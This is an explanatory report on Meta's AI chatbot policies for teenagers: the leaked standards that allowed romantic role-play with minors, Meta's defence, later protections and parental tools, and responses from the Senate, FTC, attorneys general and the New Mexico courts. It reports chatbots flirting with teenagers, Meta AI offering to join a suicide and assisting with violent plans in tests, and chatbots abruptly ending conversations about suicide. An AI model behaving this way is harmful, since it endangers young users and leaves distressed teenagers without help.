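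It would be a mistake to blame Meta merely for having a detailed rulebook. If a company wrote no rules down, its chatbot would still have tendencies, and outsiders would find it harder to learn the reasons for them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who called the report grim, also wrote that such documents are among the best guides to how a chatbot will behave, and he wanted AI companies to be more open about them.

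### Meta's defence

Meta removed the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them in early August. Its spokesman Andy Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He gave Bellan a slightly different explanation, saying that incorrect "notes and annotations" had been added to an underlying document. He also told her that Meta no longer let its chatbots have flirtatious or romantic conversations with children, although users aged 13 and over could still talk to the chatbots.

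The reported approvals are the main problem with this defence. If the staff who approved the standards had read the passages on children, those passages were company policy, whatever Meta thought of them later. The staff may instead have approved more than 200 pages without reading every example, which is plausible at a large company but would mean that the chief ethicist's approval offered little protection. Or someone may have added the passages after the approvals. This explanation best fits Stone's remark about annotations, and it would mean that contractors were training chatbots with instructions about children that no senior person had checked. Stone's published statements don't show which of these happened.

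The passages on children include a general permission, examples of it, reasons, and matching examples of what went too far. Meta used the same method elsewhere in the document. According to Jackson, a chatbot could write statements that demeaned people because of their race but could not dehumanise them, and a pair of examples marked the boundary. Stone told Reuters that Meta had not revised other passages that the news agency had flagged. The rules on children seem to follow the document's normal style, which makes an editing accident less likely but doesn't show whether Meta's leaders knew what the passages said.

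The examples may have been consistent with the policies Stone cited, which he said banned "sexualized" role-play. The standards also banned descriptions of sexual actions but permitted romance. If Meta did not count romance as sexual, a reviewer could have followed both sets of rules. Belanger noted that users had to guess how Meta defined "sexualized."

Meta's timing also counts against it. The Journal's report and Fairplay's letter had alerted Meta to the problem by May, and a search of the rules for anything on romance and children would have found the passages then. Markey complained that Meta changed nothing until Reuters made the document public. Meta actually made the change shortly before publication, but only after it learned that the report was coming.

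Stone also said that chatbots were prohibited from having such conversations with minors, but admitted that Meta had enforced the ban inconsistently. It is hard to see how enforcement could have been consistent while these standards were in use, since a contractor who checked them would have found that such conversations were allowed.

Reports from children were unlikely to make up for this. Stone told Belanger that young users could report a chatbot's message the same way they would report a person's. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer and child safety whistleblower, answered that most teenagers don't use tools labelled "Report", and that a teenager upset by a chatbot's sexual advance would not know which category to choose. In Meta AI, users could mark a "bad response" but could not report the conversation as abusive.

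### The revised guidelines for contractors

In autumn 2025 Business Insider published excerpts from newer guidelines that contractors were using to train and test Meta's chatbots. Fox News, summarizing the report, called the guidelines a clear shift. They required chatbots to refuse any request for sexual role-play involving minors. They barred chatbots from describing or endorsing sexual relationships between adults and children, and from explaining how to obtain child sexual abuse material. The ban also covered romantic role-play involving minors, according to Particle.news' *Meta Tightens Chatbot Rules After Leak Shows Stricter Child-Safety Bans*.

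The most important change concerns romance. The old standards let a chatbot begin a love scene with a teenager but required it to stop short of sexual acts. The new guidelines require it to refuse the love scene. That rule is easier to apply, because contract reviewers no longer have to judge how far a romantic conversation with a 15-year-old may go, and it leaves less room for the gradual escalation that the Journal recorded.

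Another new rule barred chatbots from role-play that portrays a character under 18. It covered the chatbot's own part, so it applied even when the user was an adult. As written, the new guidelines largely met Fairplay's demand for an end to companions that simulate children, at least for role-play.

The rules allowed some conversations about abuse. Chatbots could discuss child exploitation in an academic or preventive context and explain in general terms how grooming works, meaning the way an abuser gains a child's trust. They could also give minors non-sexual advice about social problems. These exceptions are sensible. A teenager who is uneasy about an adult's messages, for example, may need to know how grooming works.

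The revised guidelines kept the age limit of 13 in one place. Fox News lists a ban on sexualising children under 13 "in any way", and Particle.news also mentions sexualised descriptions of children under 13. Neither gives an equivalent rule for describing a teenager outside role-play. The full guidelines may contain one, and the bans on sexual and romantic role-play would cover many of the worst cases anyway. Still, the age limit had drawn so much criticism in August that it is surprising to see it in the revision without a clear statement about 13- to 17-year-olds.

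Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy against sexualised or romantic role-play involving minors and that the company had further guardrails. In his first statement to Reuters, in August, he had described the policy as covering "sexualized" role-play, without mentioning romance. The addition closes the gap in his earlier defence and suggests that Meta had clarified or changed its policy, rather than simply deleting some mistaken examples.

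Tighter guidelines improve a chatbot only after reviewers apply them and engineers retrain or filter the model accordingly. The excerpts are good evidence of what Meta wanted from its contractors in autumn 2025 but much weaker evidence of what teenagers then encountered.

### What Meta has not published

Neither the original standards nor the revised guidelines are public in full. Meta declined to give Reuters the updated document in August 2025. Sarah Gardner, who leads the child safety group Heat Initiative, told Bellan she would not take Meta's word that it had removed the passages. She said the company should release the new rules so parents could read them. Part of the new rules became public when Business Insider published leaked excerpts.

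The Reuters report also doesn't say when Meta added the permission, who wrote it or how long it applied. Few reviewers would have used it if it had applied for only a few weeks, but if it dated from the launch of Meta's chatbots in 2023, it could have influenced the judgements behind every version that teenagers used for almost two years.

Josh Hawley (2025), a Republican senator, asked for this history the day after the report appeared. He requested every draft and version of the standards, including regional ones, and records showing who decided to change them and why. Meta missed his first deadline, blaming a technical problem, and later began giving documents to a Senate subcommittee, Fox News reported. Documents given to a subcommittee do not automatically become public. Markey separately asked how examples got into the document and who had to approve them, and Meta's claim of an error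 depends on the answers.

Hawley also asked what Meta's chatbots do when the company doesn't know how old a user is. The published parts of the rules cover users who say they are children or who the reviewer can see are children. They don't address teenagers who signed up as adults and never mention their age.

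## What protections did Meta introduce for teenagers, and were they delivered?

Between August 2025 and October 2026, Meta announced about ten measures to protect teenagers who use its chatbots. It delivered most of them, though parents waited until April 2026 for the first major new tool. Meta had also promised parents a switch to turn off AI characters, but never released it because it suspended teenagers' access to the characters first. That suspension was probably still in force in December 2026. Meta AI, the general chatbot, remained open to users aged 13 and over.

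Some of the measures change the chatbot's answers by retraining the model under stricter guidelines. A retrained chatbot can still answer badly, particularly in kinds of conversation that its training did not include.

The app enforces the age block outside the model. It checks the age on the account and removes the button that opens an AI character if the user is a teenager, so teenagers can't get around the block by persuading a chatbot. Parental supervision tools work only after a family has linked a parent's account to the teenager's.

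Meta also uses software to find teenagers who gave an adult's birth date. The software looks for signs that a user is young and moves suspected teenagers into Teen Accounts.

### The interim changes of August 2025

Meta announced the first changes on 29 August 2025, two weeks after the report on its Content Risk Standards. It was training its chatbots not to flirt with minors or discuss suicide and self-harm with them, and was limiting which AI characters minors could use. Spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters (2025) that these steps were temporary while the company developed longer-term ones.

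The Decoder (2025), summarising a TechCrunch report, added eating disorders to the list of subjects. The chatbots were supposed to direct teenagers who raised these subjects to professional help. Another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that Meta's earlier guidelines had been inadequate. That went further than Stone's explanation earlier in the month, which blamed erroneous examples.

Meta also stopped minors from using characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", limiting them to characters focused on education and creativity. Apparently some teenagers could still access the blocked characters until then, despite a reported earlier ban on user-made characters for teen accounts. 404 Media reported in 2025 that Instagram was blocking minors from AI Studio, and Meta did not immediately explain why.

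Enforcing a ban on certain subjects is harder than removing certain characters because it requires judgement. Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at RAND, observed in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* that a conversation with a chatbot can start innocently and develop in various directions. The model has to detect when a chat about stress at school has become one about self-harm.

The changes were due to reach all teen accounts in English-speaking countries over the following weeks, according to MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*. Common Sense Media ran a retest during that period, on 12 September, and still got harmful replies about eating disorders. Either the retraining had not worked or it had not yet reached the test accounts. By mid-October, Meta was describing both the retraining and the smaller choice of characters as existing protections.

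### The film-ratings standard

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced that Teen Accounts on Instagram would by default show only material comparable to a film rated PG-13, which in the United States warns parents about content unsuitable for children under 13. Newsday reported that the same standard would apply to AI chats and that teenagers would need a parent's permission to change their settings. Three days later Mosseri and Wang (2025), the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that the standard had begun to reach AI chats in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

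Raters judge a finished film, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time and nobody can check them all in advance, so its rating can only be a target. Mosseri and Wang called it a goal and gave no figure for how often the chatbots had to meet it.

PG-13 films often contain romance, so the PG-13 standard alone would not have ruled out the love scenes that Meta's old rules allowed. Meta still needed its separate instruction that chatbots must not have romantic conversations with teenagers.

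Meta used the PG-13 label for six months. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the trade body behind the ratings, it reworded its October post to describe the standard as "inspired by" film ratings for ages 13 and over and by feedback from parents. In an update note dated 16 April, Meta added that the association had not worked on the settings and did not endorse them, and that content moderation differs from a ratings board. The note announced no change in the chatbot's behaviour.

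### The parental switch that never arrived

In their October post, Mosseri and Wang also promised new controls that would let parents turn off all one-to-one chats with AI characters or block particular characters. Parents would also see the topics their teenagers discussed with the characters and with Meta AI. Meta planned to introduce these controls first on Instagram in early 2026, in the same four countries. Parents using supervision could already limit total time on an app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

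The planned switch did not cover Meta AI. Mosseri and Wang wrote that the assistant would stay available because it offered useful information and educational opportunities, and that age-appropriate protections would be on by default. In Common Sense Media's tests that summer, Meta AI had offered to join a suicide. A parent worried about that finding could have limited their teenager's time on Instagram but could not have removed the chatbot.

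Meta changed its plans before releasing the parental controls. On 23 January 2026, it announced in another update to its October post that it was building a new version of its AI characters, which would come with the controls. Until that version was ready, teenagers worldwide would lose access to the existing characters, starting "in the coming weeks". The suspension covered users with a teenager's birth date and those whom Meta's software suspected of being teenagers.

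Meta did not want to build the controls twice, spokesperson Sophie Vogel said in a Verge report reprinted in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. She said Meta was developing the new characters for both adults and teenagers. This explains why Meta delayed the controls, but not why it suspended teenagers' access to the existing characters. Meta could have left those characters running for teenagers while it built the new ones, as it did for adults.

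Outside pressure may have played a part. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that the announcement came the week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children, and that Character.AI had announced its own ban on teenagers the previous autumn. Meta mentioned neither the trial nor Character.AI's ban in its note.

In January, Landymore complained in *Meta Just Quietly Admitted a Major Defeat on AI* that the tools promised for early 2026 had not arrived. The complaint was premature then, but by late April The American Bazaar (2026) was reporting that Meta had changed its plan to let parents block characters.

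The suspension protects more teenagers than the switch would have, because it applies to every user Meta identifies as a teenager. The switch would have helped only if a parent had set up supervision, knew about the characters and decided to turn them off. The suspension also gave Fairplay and its allies part of what they had demanded in May 2025, an end to companion chatbots for minors, though Meta plans to bring the characters back.

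### What parents can see

Meta released the topic list to parents in April 2026, somewhat later than the "early" 2026 it had planned, but more widely. The list was available in Facebook and Messenger as well as Instagram, and Meta added Brazil to the first four countries. Meta said in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) that other countries would follow within weeks.

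Software sorts a teenager's questions to Meta AI into broad subjects such as School, Entertainment or Health and Wellbeing. Parents who use supervision can see a list of up to ten subjects from the past seven days, including any that Meta AI refused to discuss, but they can't read the questions or the answers. In the examples on Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a request for an after-school snack appears as Lifestyle, and a question about a friend's trouble with his siblings appears as Relationships. The teenager can see the list too.

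Parents can tap a subject to see its categories, but Meta lists every category in that subject even if the teenager discussed only one. Health and Well-being, for example, includes physical health, emotional health and substance use, so a parent sees the same entry whether the teenager asked about a sore knee or about drugs. Very short messages may not produce a subject at all.

Parents therefore can't tell from the list whether their teenager is in danger, but its vagueness protects teenagers' privacy. A 16-year-old can ask Meta AI about their identity or a difficult relationship without a parent reading the question. Meta presents the list as a way to start a conversation, and worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on questions for parents to ask. One is whether the teenager would tell a parent about feeling uncomfortable with something an AI said.

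In the same announcement, Meta introduced an AI Wellbeing Expert Council, which combined members of its existing advisory groups with new specialists in responsible AI. Council members meet regularly with Meta's teams and comment on products in development. Meta did not mention the council having any power to stop a release.

For about five months, parents could see the topics their teenagers discussed with Meta's chatbot inside its social apps, but not in the separate Meta AI app. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta extended supervision to that app on 5 October 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the extension as global. The April launch had also left out WhatsApp, where people can use Meta AI too.

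### Alerts about suicide and self-harm

Meta treats suicide and self-harm differently from other subjects. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Meta announced alerts for parents whose teenagers repeatedly searched Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm, and said it was working on similar alerts for AI conversations. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) reports that the AI alerts began on 16 July for parents using Instagram supervision in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Meta promised to extend them worldwide by the end of 2026.

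A dedicated AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. A person reads each conversation it flags before Meta alerts the parent. Meta said in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) that it would send an alert even if the teenager's intent was ambiguous, and accepted that some alerts would be unnecessary.

The human check is important because few conversations involve a real risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 conversations do. A system that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would also flag 999 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations would involve a real risk, and without a reviewer, more than 900 parents would receive a frightening message needlessly. Meta has published no error rates for its system. The check also means that Meta's reviewers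 read some of teenagers' most private messages.

Larry Magid, who runs ConnectSafely, the organisation behind the parents' guide on Meta's website, supported the alerts. He said teenagers have a right to privacy, but parents need to know if their child may be in danger. His argument is persuasive for most families, but less so when the parent is causing the distress. Meta's announcement described no exception for a teenager who tells the chatbot about abuse at home.

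Meta also reconsidered what the chatbot should say. In August 2025, it had trained its chatbots to avoid the subject of suicide and direct teenagers to help. Even before then, the Washington Post columnist had found that Meta AI often ended the conversation when he mentioned suicide bluntly. A refusal avoids a dangerous answer but can leave a frightened teenager feeling dismissed. For the July update, more than 75 clinicians reviewed Meta AI's answers to hundreds of prompts. Meta said it was using their comments to make the chatbot acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly.

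The July announcement included two other measures. Limited Content, a stricter Instagram setting that parents can choose, now also makes Meta AI decline more kinds of request. Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services if an adult or teenager seemed at imminent risk of suicide, but gave no date for it. It already contacts emergency services about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and did so more than 19,000 times in 2025.

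### Critics called the changes late and left to parents

Newsday reported that James Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, called the October 2025 controls "an insufficient, reactive concession" and accused Meta of acting slowly on an urgent problem. Mosseri and Wang had written that changes affecting billions of users required care, and that Meta would keep adapting its protections as AI evolved.

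Meta may have taken a few extra months over the topic list to be careful, but that is a weaker excuse for the delay in the suicide alerts. Around the start of September 2025, OpenAI promised parental controls within 120 days, including alerts to parents if their teenager was in acute distress. Meta launched comparable alerts more than ten months after that promise, even though Common Sense Media's findings on suicide had been public since August 2025.

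The charge that Meta acts only under pressure is harder to dispute. It made the August changes after Reuters published the company's internal rules, and suspended the characters a week before a trial. Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, told Fortune that Meta had introduced the Instagram search alerts because it was on trial in two states. The timing alone doesn't prove that motive. Measures adopted under pressure can still work, but the pattern gives critics reason to expect Meta to act on future problems only after others expose them.

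Golin objected mainly to relying on parents at all. In Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask* (2026), he said Meta was making parents monitor their children when it should have built a safe product. He had told Fortune in February that all children deserve protection, whether or not their parents have enrolled in supervision. He argued that nobody should market a product to teenagers if it is safe only with a parent's help.

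This objection applies only to the topic list, the suicide alerts and the Limited Content setting, which depend on a parent. The retraining, the film-ratings standard and the suspension of characters protect teenagers automatically. But the parental tools are the main protections added since January 2026 for Meta AI, the chatbot teenagers can still use. Parents who set up supervision are probably more attentive than average, so the alerts may miss many of the teenagers who most need an adult to notice.

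Fairplay also argued that Meta's chatbots mainly serve to keep young people on its platforms through unhealthy emotional attachments, and that Meta should withdraw them from minors. When Fairplay made that statement on 23 April 2026, Meta had announced that it was suspending the characters most obviously suited to attachment, but minors' access to the general assistant remained in dispute. Among other companies, OpenAI admits users from 13 with a parent's consent, while Anthropic restricts its chatbot Claude to adults, according to ABC News.

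Meta argues that teenagers benefit from AI and that families should decide how they use it. Mosseri and Wang cited learning to code and getting help with difficult school subjects. In its general response to lawsuits over young users, Meta says it has listened to parents and made real changes, including Teen Accounts and tools for parents. For families who want their teenagers to use AI under supervision, these tools improve on what existed in August 2025, when parents could see only which characters their teenager had messaged. But parents could not switch off Meta AI when Meta announced the controls in October 2025, and its April and July 2026 announcements did not add a way to do so.

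### Do the measures work, and how many families use them?

Meta had begun applying its film-ratings standard to AI chats in the United States when CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran the tests described earlier, in November and December 2025. Meta AI still assisted with violent plans in nearly all its responses. The standard may not have reached every account by then, and some of the test accounts were in Ireland, which was not among the first four countries to receive it. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the standard had not made Meta AI safe for young teenagers.

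Also in November, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab judged Meta AI's mental health support unfavourably, about two months after Meta had begun retraining the chatbot to direct teenagers to experts. Meta AI did much better in the Canadian audit of summer 2026, but that audit tested a separate filter as well as the model, so it doesn't show which of Meta's measures for teenagers, if any, caused the improvement.

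No comparable test has examined whether the topic list is accurate or whether the suicide alerts reach parents in time. Fairplay asks people to judge both tools by Meta's record. It says *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a report it co-wrote in autumn 2025, found that nearly two-thirds of the safety tools Meta advertised for Instagram Teen Accounts did not work or did not exist. That finding is a good reason to test the new tools before trusting them, but it isn't evidence that they fail, because the report came out before they existed.

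There is even less information about how many families use supervision. Meta said in April 2026 that the number of American teenagers enrolled had more than doubled since the previous year, but gave no starting figure. That could mean a rise from 2% of teenagers to 5%, which would leave 95% unsupervised by these tools, or from 30% to 65%, which would make the tools a serious safeguard. Meta has the figure, and publishing it would largely settle how much weight Golin's objection deserves.

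Better evidence may come from a settlement Meta announced with 52 attorneys general in August 2026, subject to court approval. An independent auditor would check Meta's compliance every year for five years, including how it finds teenagers who registered as adults. But the terms Meta (2026) listed do not mention chatbots. In *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, Fairplay told Gioino (2026) that the deal relied too much on tools for parents and too little on restricting harmful features.

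### Where things stood in December 2026

In June 2026, Meta still stated on its help page that users under 18 could chat with Meta AI but not with AI characters, and that it had removed their entry points to AI Studio. Since then, there has been no sign that Meta has restored the characters for teenagers or released the new version that was supposed to include parental controls. If the suspension still holds, teenagers have been without the characters for most of 2026.

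The suicide alerts are due to reach parents worldwide by the end of December. In late October, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) said Meta's self-harm alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI.

Meta still makes playful AI for young users. On 28 October 2026, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids* that Meta had launched Waddle World, which gives children a "Tamagotchi-style" pet to raise. The app is separate from Meta AI and the suspended characters, which are covered below.

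| Measure | Promised | Delivered | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining to avoid romance, self-harm and eating disorders | 29 August 2025, over the following weeks | By mid-October 2025, according to Meta | Meta's chatbots on teen accounts, first in English-speaking countries | Teenagers whom Meta took for adults |
| Fewer AI characters | 29 August 2025, over the following weeks | By mid-October 2025, according to Meta | Sexualised and other unsuitable characters | Meta AI |
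| Film-ratings standard for AI chats | 14 October 2025 | From October 2025, in four countries first | Replies to teenagers by default | Any published measure of success |
| Switch to turn off or block AI characters | 17 October 2025, for early 2026 | No; postponed to the new version of the characters | One-to-one chats with characters | Meta AI |
| Topic list for parents | 17 October 2025, for early 2026 | April 2026 in three social apps; 5 October 2026 in the Meta AI app | Broad subjects from the past seven days | The messages themselves; families without supervision |
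| Suspension of AI characters for teenagers | 23 January 2026, within weeks | In force by June 2026 | Registered and suspected teenagers worldwide | Meta AI; any end date |
| New AI characters with parental controls | 23 January 2026, no date | No sign of release | Adults and teenagers | Details of the new characters |
| Suicide and self-harm alerts | February 2026, no date | 16 July 2026 in four countries; worldwide due by the end of 2026 | Conversations with Meta AI that suggest a risk | Families without supervision |
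| Limited Content setting for Meta AI | July 2026 | July 2026 through Instagram; 5 October 2026 in the Meta AI app | A wider range of refused requests | Teenagers whose parents don't choose it |
| Contact with emergency services | July 2026, no date | No sign of release | Adults and teenagers at imminent risk of suicide | Less urgent cases |

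## How did governments and courts respond to Meta's chatbots?

Within a month of the Reuters report on Meta's Content Risk Standards, a Senate subcommittee opened an investigation, 44 attorneys general sent AI companies a joint warning, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, ordered Meta to hand over information. None of these actions imposed a fine on Meta or required it to change a chatbot.

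In 2026, Meta lost large sums in lawsuits that states had filed in 2023, mainly over Facebook and Instagram. One of these lawsuits, brought by New Mexico, also involved chatbots. Documents from that case show which senior staff objected to Meta's plans for AI characters and what they understood Mark Zuckerberg to have decided.

### The Senate inquiry

Republican senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, opened an inquiry on 15 August 2025, the day after the Reuters report. His office announced in *'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025) that the subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's generative AI enabled exploitation, deception or other criminal harm to children, and whether Meta had misled the public. Hawley told Zuckerberg to preserve all relevant records immediately.

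A chairman's letter is a request, but a Senate committee can issue a subpoena if a company refuses. The subcommittee can hold hearings, publish what it learns and propose laws, but it can't fine Meta or order it to withdraw a product.

Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again in September, two days after Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and other witnesses testified. In *Hawley Letter to Meta*, Hawley (2025) said the testimony had expanded the investigation's scope and that safeguards and parental controls often seemed to be missing or unworkable. He also wrote that more than 70% of American children were using AI chatbots. Torney's poll found a similar figure, but it covered only teenagers.

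Senator Hawley also demanded documents from other technology companies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Meta eventually gave the subcommittee documents. Hawley then introduced a bill in October to keep minors away from AI companions.

A Senate letter of 19 August raised a different concern about privacy (Senator Schatz's office, 2025). It warned that children probably don't understand what happens to the information they share with a chatbot, which could leave them open to manipulative marketing.

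### State attorneys general and Brazil

State attorneys general can sue companies under their own consumer protection laws. On 25 August 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General announced a letter signed by 44 attorneys general and led by those of Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina (*Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders*, 2025). The signers represented 42 states and two territories, Quartz reported, and promised to use "every facet of our authority" to protect children from predatory AI products.

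The letter demanded no documents and set no deadline for changes. Its best-known line, quoted in 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, is a threat: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The word "knowingly" matters legally because a company that had received such a letter would find it harder to tell a court that it had not known of the danger.

In May, 28 attorneys general wrote only to Meta. The August letter went to 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Character Technologies, although its main example came from Meta's rules. In *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), the Tennessee Attorney General's office said Meta had approved "sexualized roleplay" with children as young as eight. That overstates the published rules, which permitted romance but not descriptions of sexual acts. The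 letter was more careful, saying Meta had approved AI assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

On 18 August, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating Meta AI Studio and Character.AI over possible breaches of privacy law and over chatbots that might mislead children by offering deceptive mental health services. Romance was not the central issue in the Texas investigation.

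Brazilian authorities made the most specific demand. On 15 August they gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with child-like personas, PPC Land reported. Meta's revised guidelines for contractors later barred such personas, but the company was by then under pressure from many sides, and outsiders can't tell which demand led to the change.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

On 10 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to report on chatbots that act as companions. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) names Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram (which Meta owns), Snap, xAI and Character Technologies.

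The FTC ordered Meta and other companies to answer questions under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without first suspecting a company of breaking the law. The order was therefore not an accusation against Meta. The companies had 45 days to respond after receiving their orders, according to PPC Land.

The FTC asked companies how they evaluated the safety of their companions, how they limited children's use of them and any harm to children, and what they told parents about the risks. It also asked about user engagement, internal governance and how companies design and categorise their characters, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Full answers from Meta should help show how its permission for romantic chats got through internal review. The public may never see those answers, because the FTC usually publishes general findings from such studies and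 withholds confidential business information.

FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak cited The Wall Street Journal's investigation of Meta's chatbots in a footnote to her statement on the study. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, described the aims as protecting children and keeping the United States ahead in a new industry.

The FTC set no date for finishing its study, Lennett reported at Tech Policy Press. DLA Piper warned that staff often need years to collect the answers, write a report and get the commission's approval to publish it. The study can't end in a fine, but the agency can open an enforcement case if it finds signs of illegal conduct.

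### New Mexico's lawsuit

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, basing the suit on an undercover operation. His office accused Meta of making misleading statements about safety, enabling child sexual exploitation through its design choices and deliberately making its apps addictive to young users, according to Fortune (2026). Early in the case, internal documents put the number of children harassed on Meta's services at 100,000 a day, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

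Torrez had to get around Section 230, a federal law that largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. He relied on two claims about Meta's own conduct:

- Under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, the state argued that Meta had deceived the public about the safety of its platforms. A jury decided this claim, which carried a fine for each violation.
- The state also argued that Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were a public nuisance, meaning something that harms the health or safety of a whole community. A judge decided this claim and could order Meta to repair the damage.

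When Torrez filed the suit, Meta AI was about three months old and AI Studio did not exist. The case began over social media, and chatbots became part of it later, as the state obtained internal documents and hired experts such as Damon McCoy, who cited Meta's own chatbot tests.

### What Meta's staff wrote about AI characters

On 26 January 2026, a week before the trial began, the court made public internal Meta messages about AI characters. The messages date from early 2024, before AI Studio opened. Reuters reported in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) that they show Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned could have sexual interactions.

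Staff also argued about characters that portray minors and that adults could use for romance. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that creating and marketing such a product was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted to stop adults from creating these characters because "it sexualizes minors". Both remarks appear in The Western Journal's account of the Reuters report.

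Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them on that point. One message says adults should not be able to interact with "U18 AIs for romance purposes", according to the Reuters report carried by Aaj TV as *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. Storyboard18 reports that he also wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers.

In general, though, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its policy in terms of choice and "non-censorship", according to the summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024. The summary also says he wanted to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex", which is not evidence that he wanted chatbots to discuss sex with children.

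In more damaging messages from March 2024, two employees wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use, and that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. One said colleagues had "pushed hard" to let parents turn generative AI off, but that the AI group's leaders had resisted, "stating Mark decision". Storyboard18 reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had warned that sexual conversation could become the main way teenagers used the chatbots and could provoke a public backlash.

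Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of using documents selectively and misrepresenting the company's decisions. He said even the documents the state chose showed Zuckerberg directing that "explicit AIs shouldn't be available to younger users" and that adults should not be able to create romantic characters under 18.

The quoted messages support Stone on both points, and they don't support a claim that Zuckerberg wanted Meta's chatbots to have explicit conversations with young teenagers. But Stone's reply omits romance for users under 18 and the rejected parental controls, the two subjects on which the March messages are most damaging to Meta. "Younger users" is also vague and may not include 16- and 17-year-olds.

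The evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand, coming from a meeting summary and from colleagues describing his views. One employee was repeating what the AI group's leaders had said he decided, and those leaders could have exaggerated his position to win an argument. New Mexico also chose the extracts to help its case. When Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, Torrez answered that the most damning information would come "from inside Meta itself", News From The States reported. That doesn't rebut the charge, because the state could still quote genuine documents selectively. Meta could strengthen its case by publishing the complete exchanges.

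Even so, the messages add a good deal to the earlier evidence. The Journal relied largely on unnamed sources for its account of Zuckerberg's role, and written records from the time now describe similar disagreements. The messages also make it harder to believe that the permission for romance in the Content Risk Standards was an editing mistake, because people at Meta were already planning romantic chatbots for minors in March 2024. This is a reasonable inference, but the quoted messages don't mention the standards.

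The Journal's tests, which began about a year after the February 2024 meeting, show how poorly Meta carried out even the limits Zuckerberg reportedly supported.

Three days before the court released the messages, Meta announced that it was suspending teenagers' access to AI characters. In its statement to Engadget, it cited the suspension as proof of its commitment to parental controls. But Meta's staff had asked for a way to turn the AI off 19 months before the company promised parents a switch that would turn off only the AI characters.

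### The $375 million verdict

The jury heard the case from 2 February to 24 March 2026, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). It found that Meta had violated the Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation. The $375 million total is the product of those two numbers, not an estimate of the harm to children.

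Jurors concluded that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*. The Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico* (2026) describes the violation as failing to disclose social media's risks to minors' mental health. Neither account mentions a finding about AI.

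The evidence that drew attention at the trial was mostly about social media too. Fortune reported that jurors saw internal calculations about the effects of a decision Zuckerberg made in 2019. Meta had no chatbot for minors to use until four years later. Torrez highlighted an internal prediction of about half a million instances of child exploitation a day. The $375 million verdict was not a penalty for Meta's chatbots.

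### The judge's orders

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury from 4 to 22 May, after refusing Meta's request to postpone it. The state asked for a ban on features it considered addictive, including autoplay, and on notifications during school and sleep hours, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026). KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm abatement* (2026) reports that the state also wanted an independent monitor and changes to the algorithms that recommend content.

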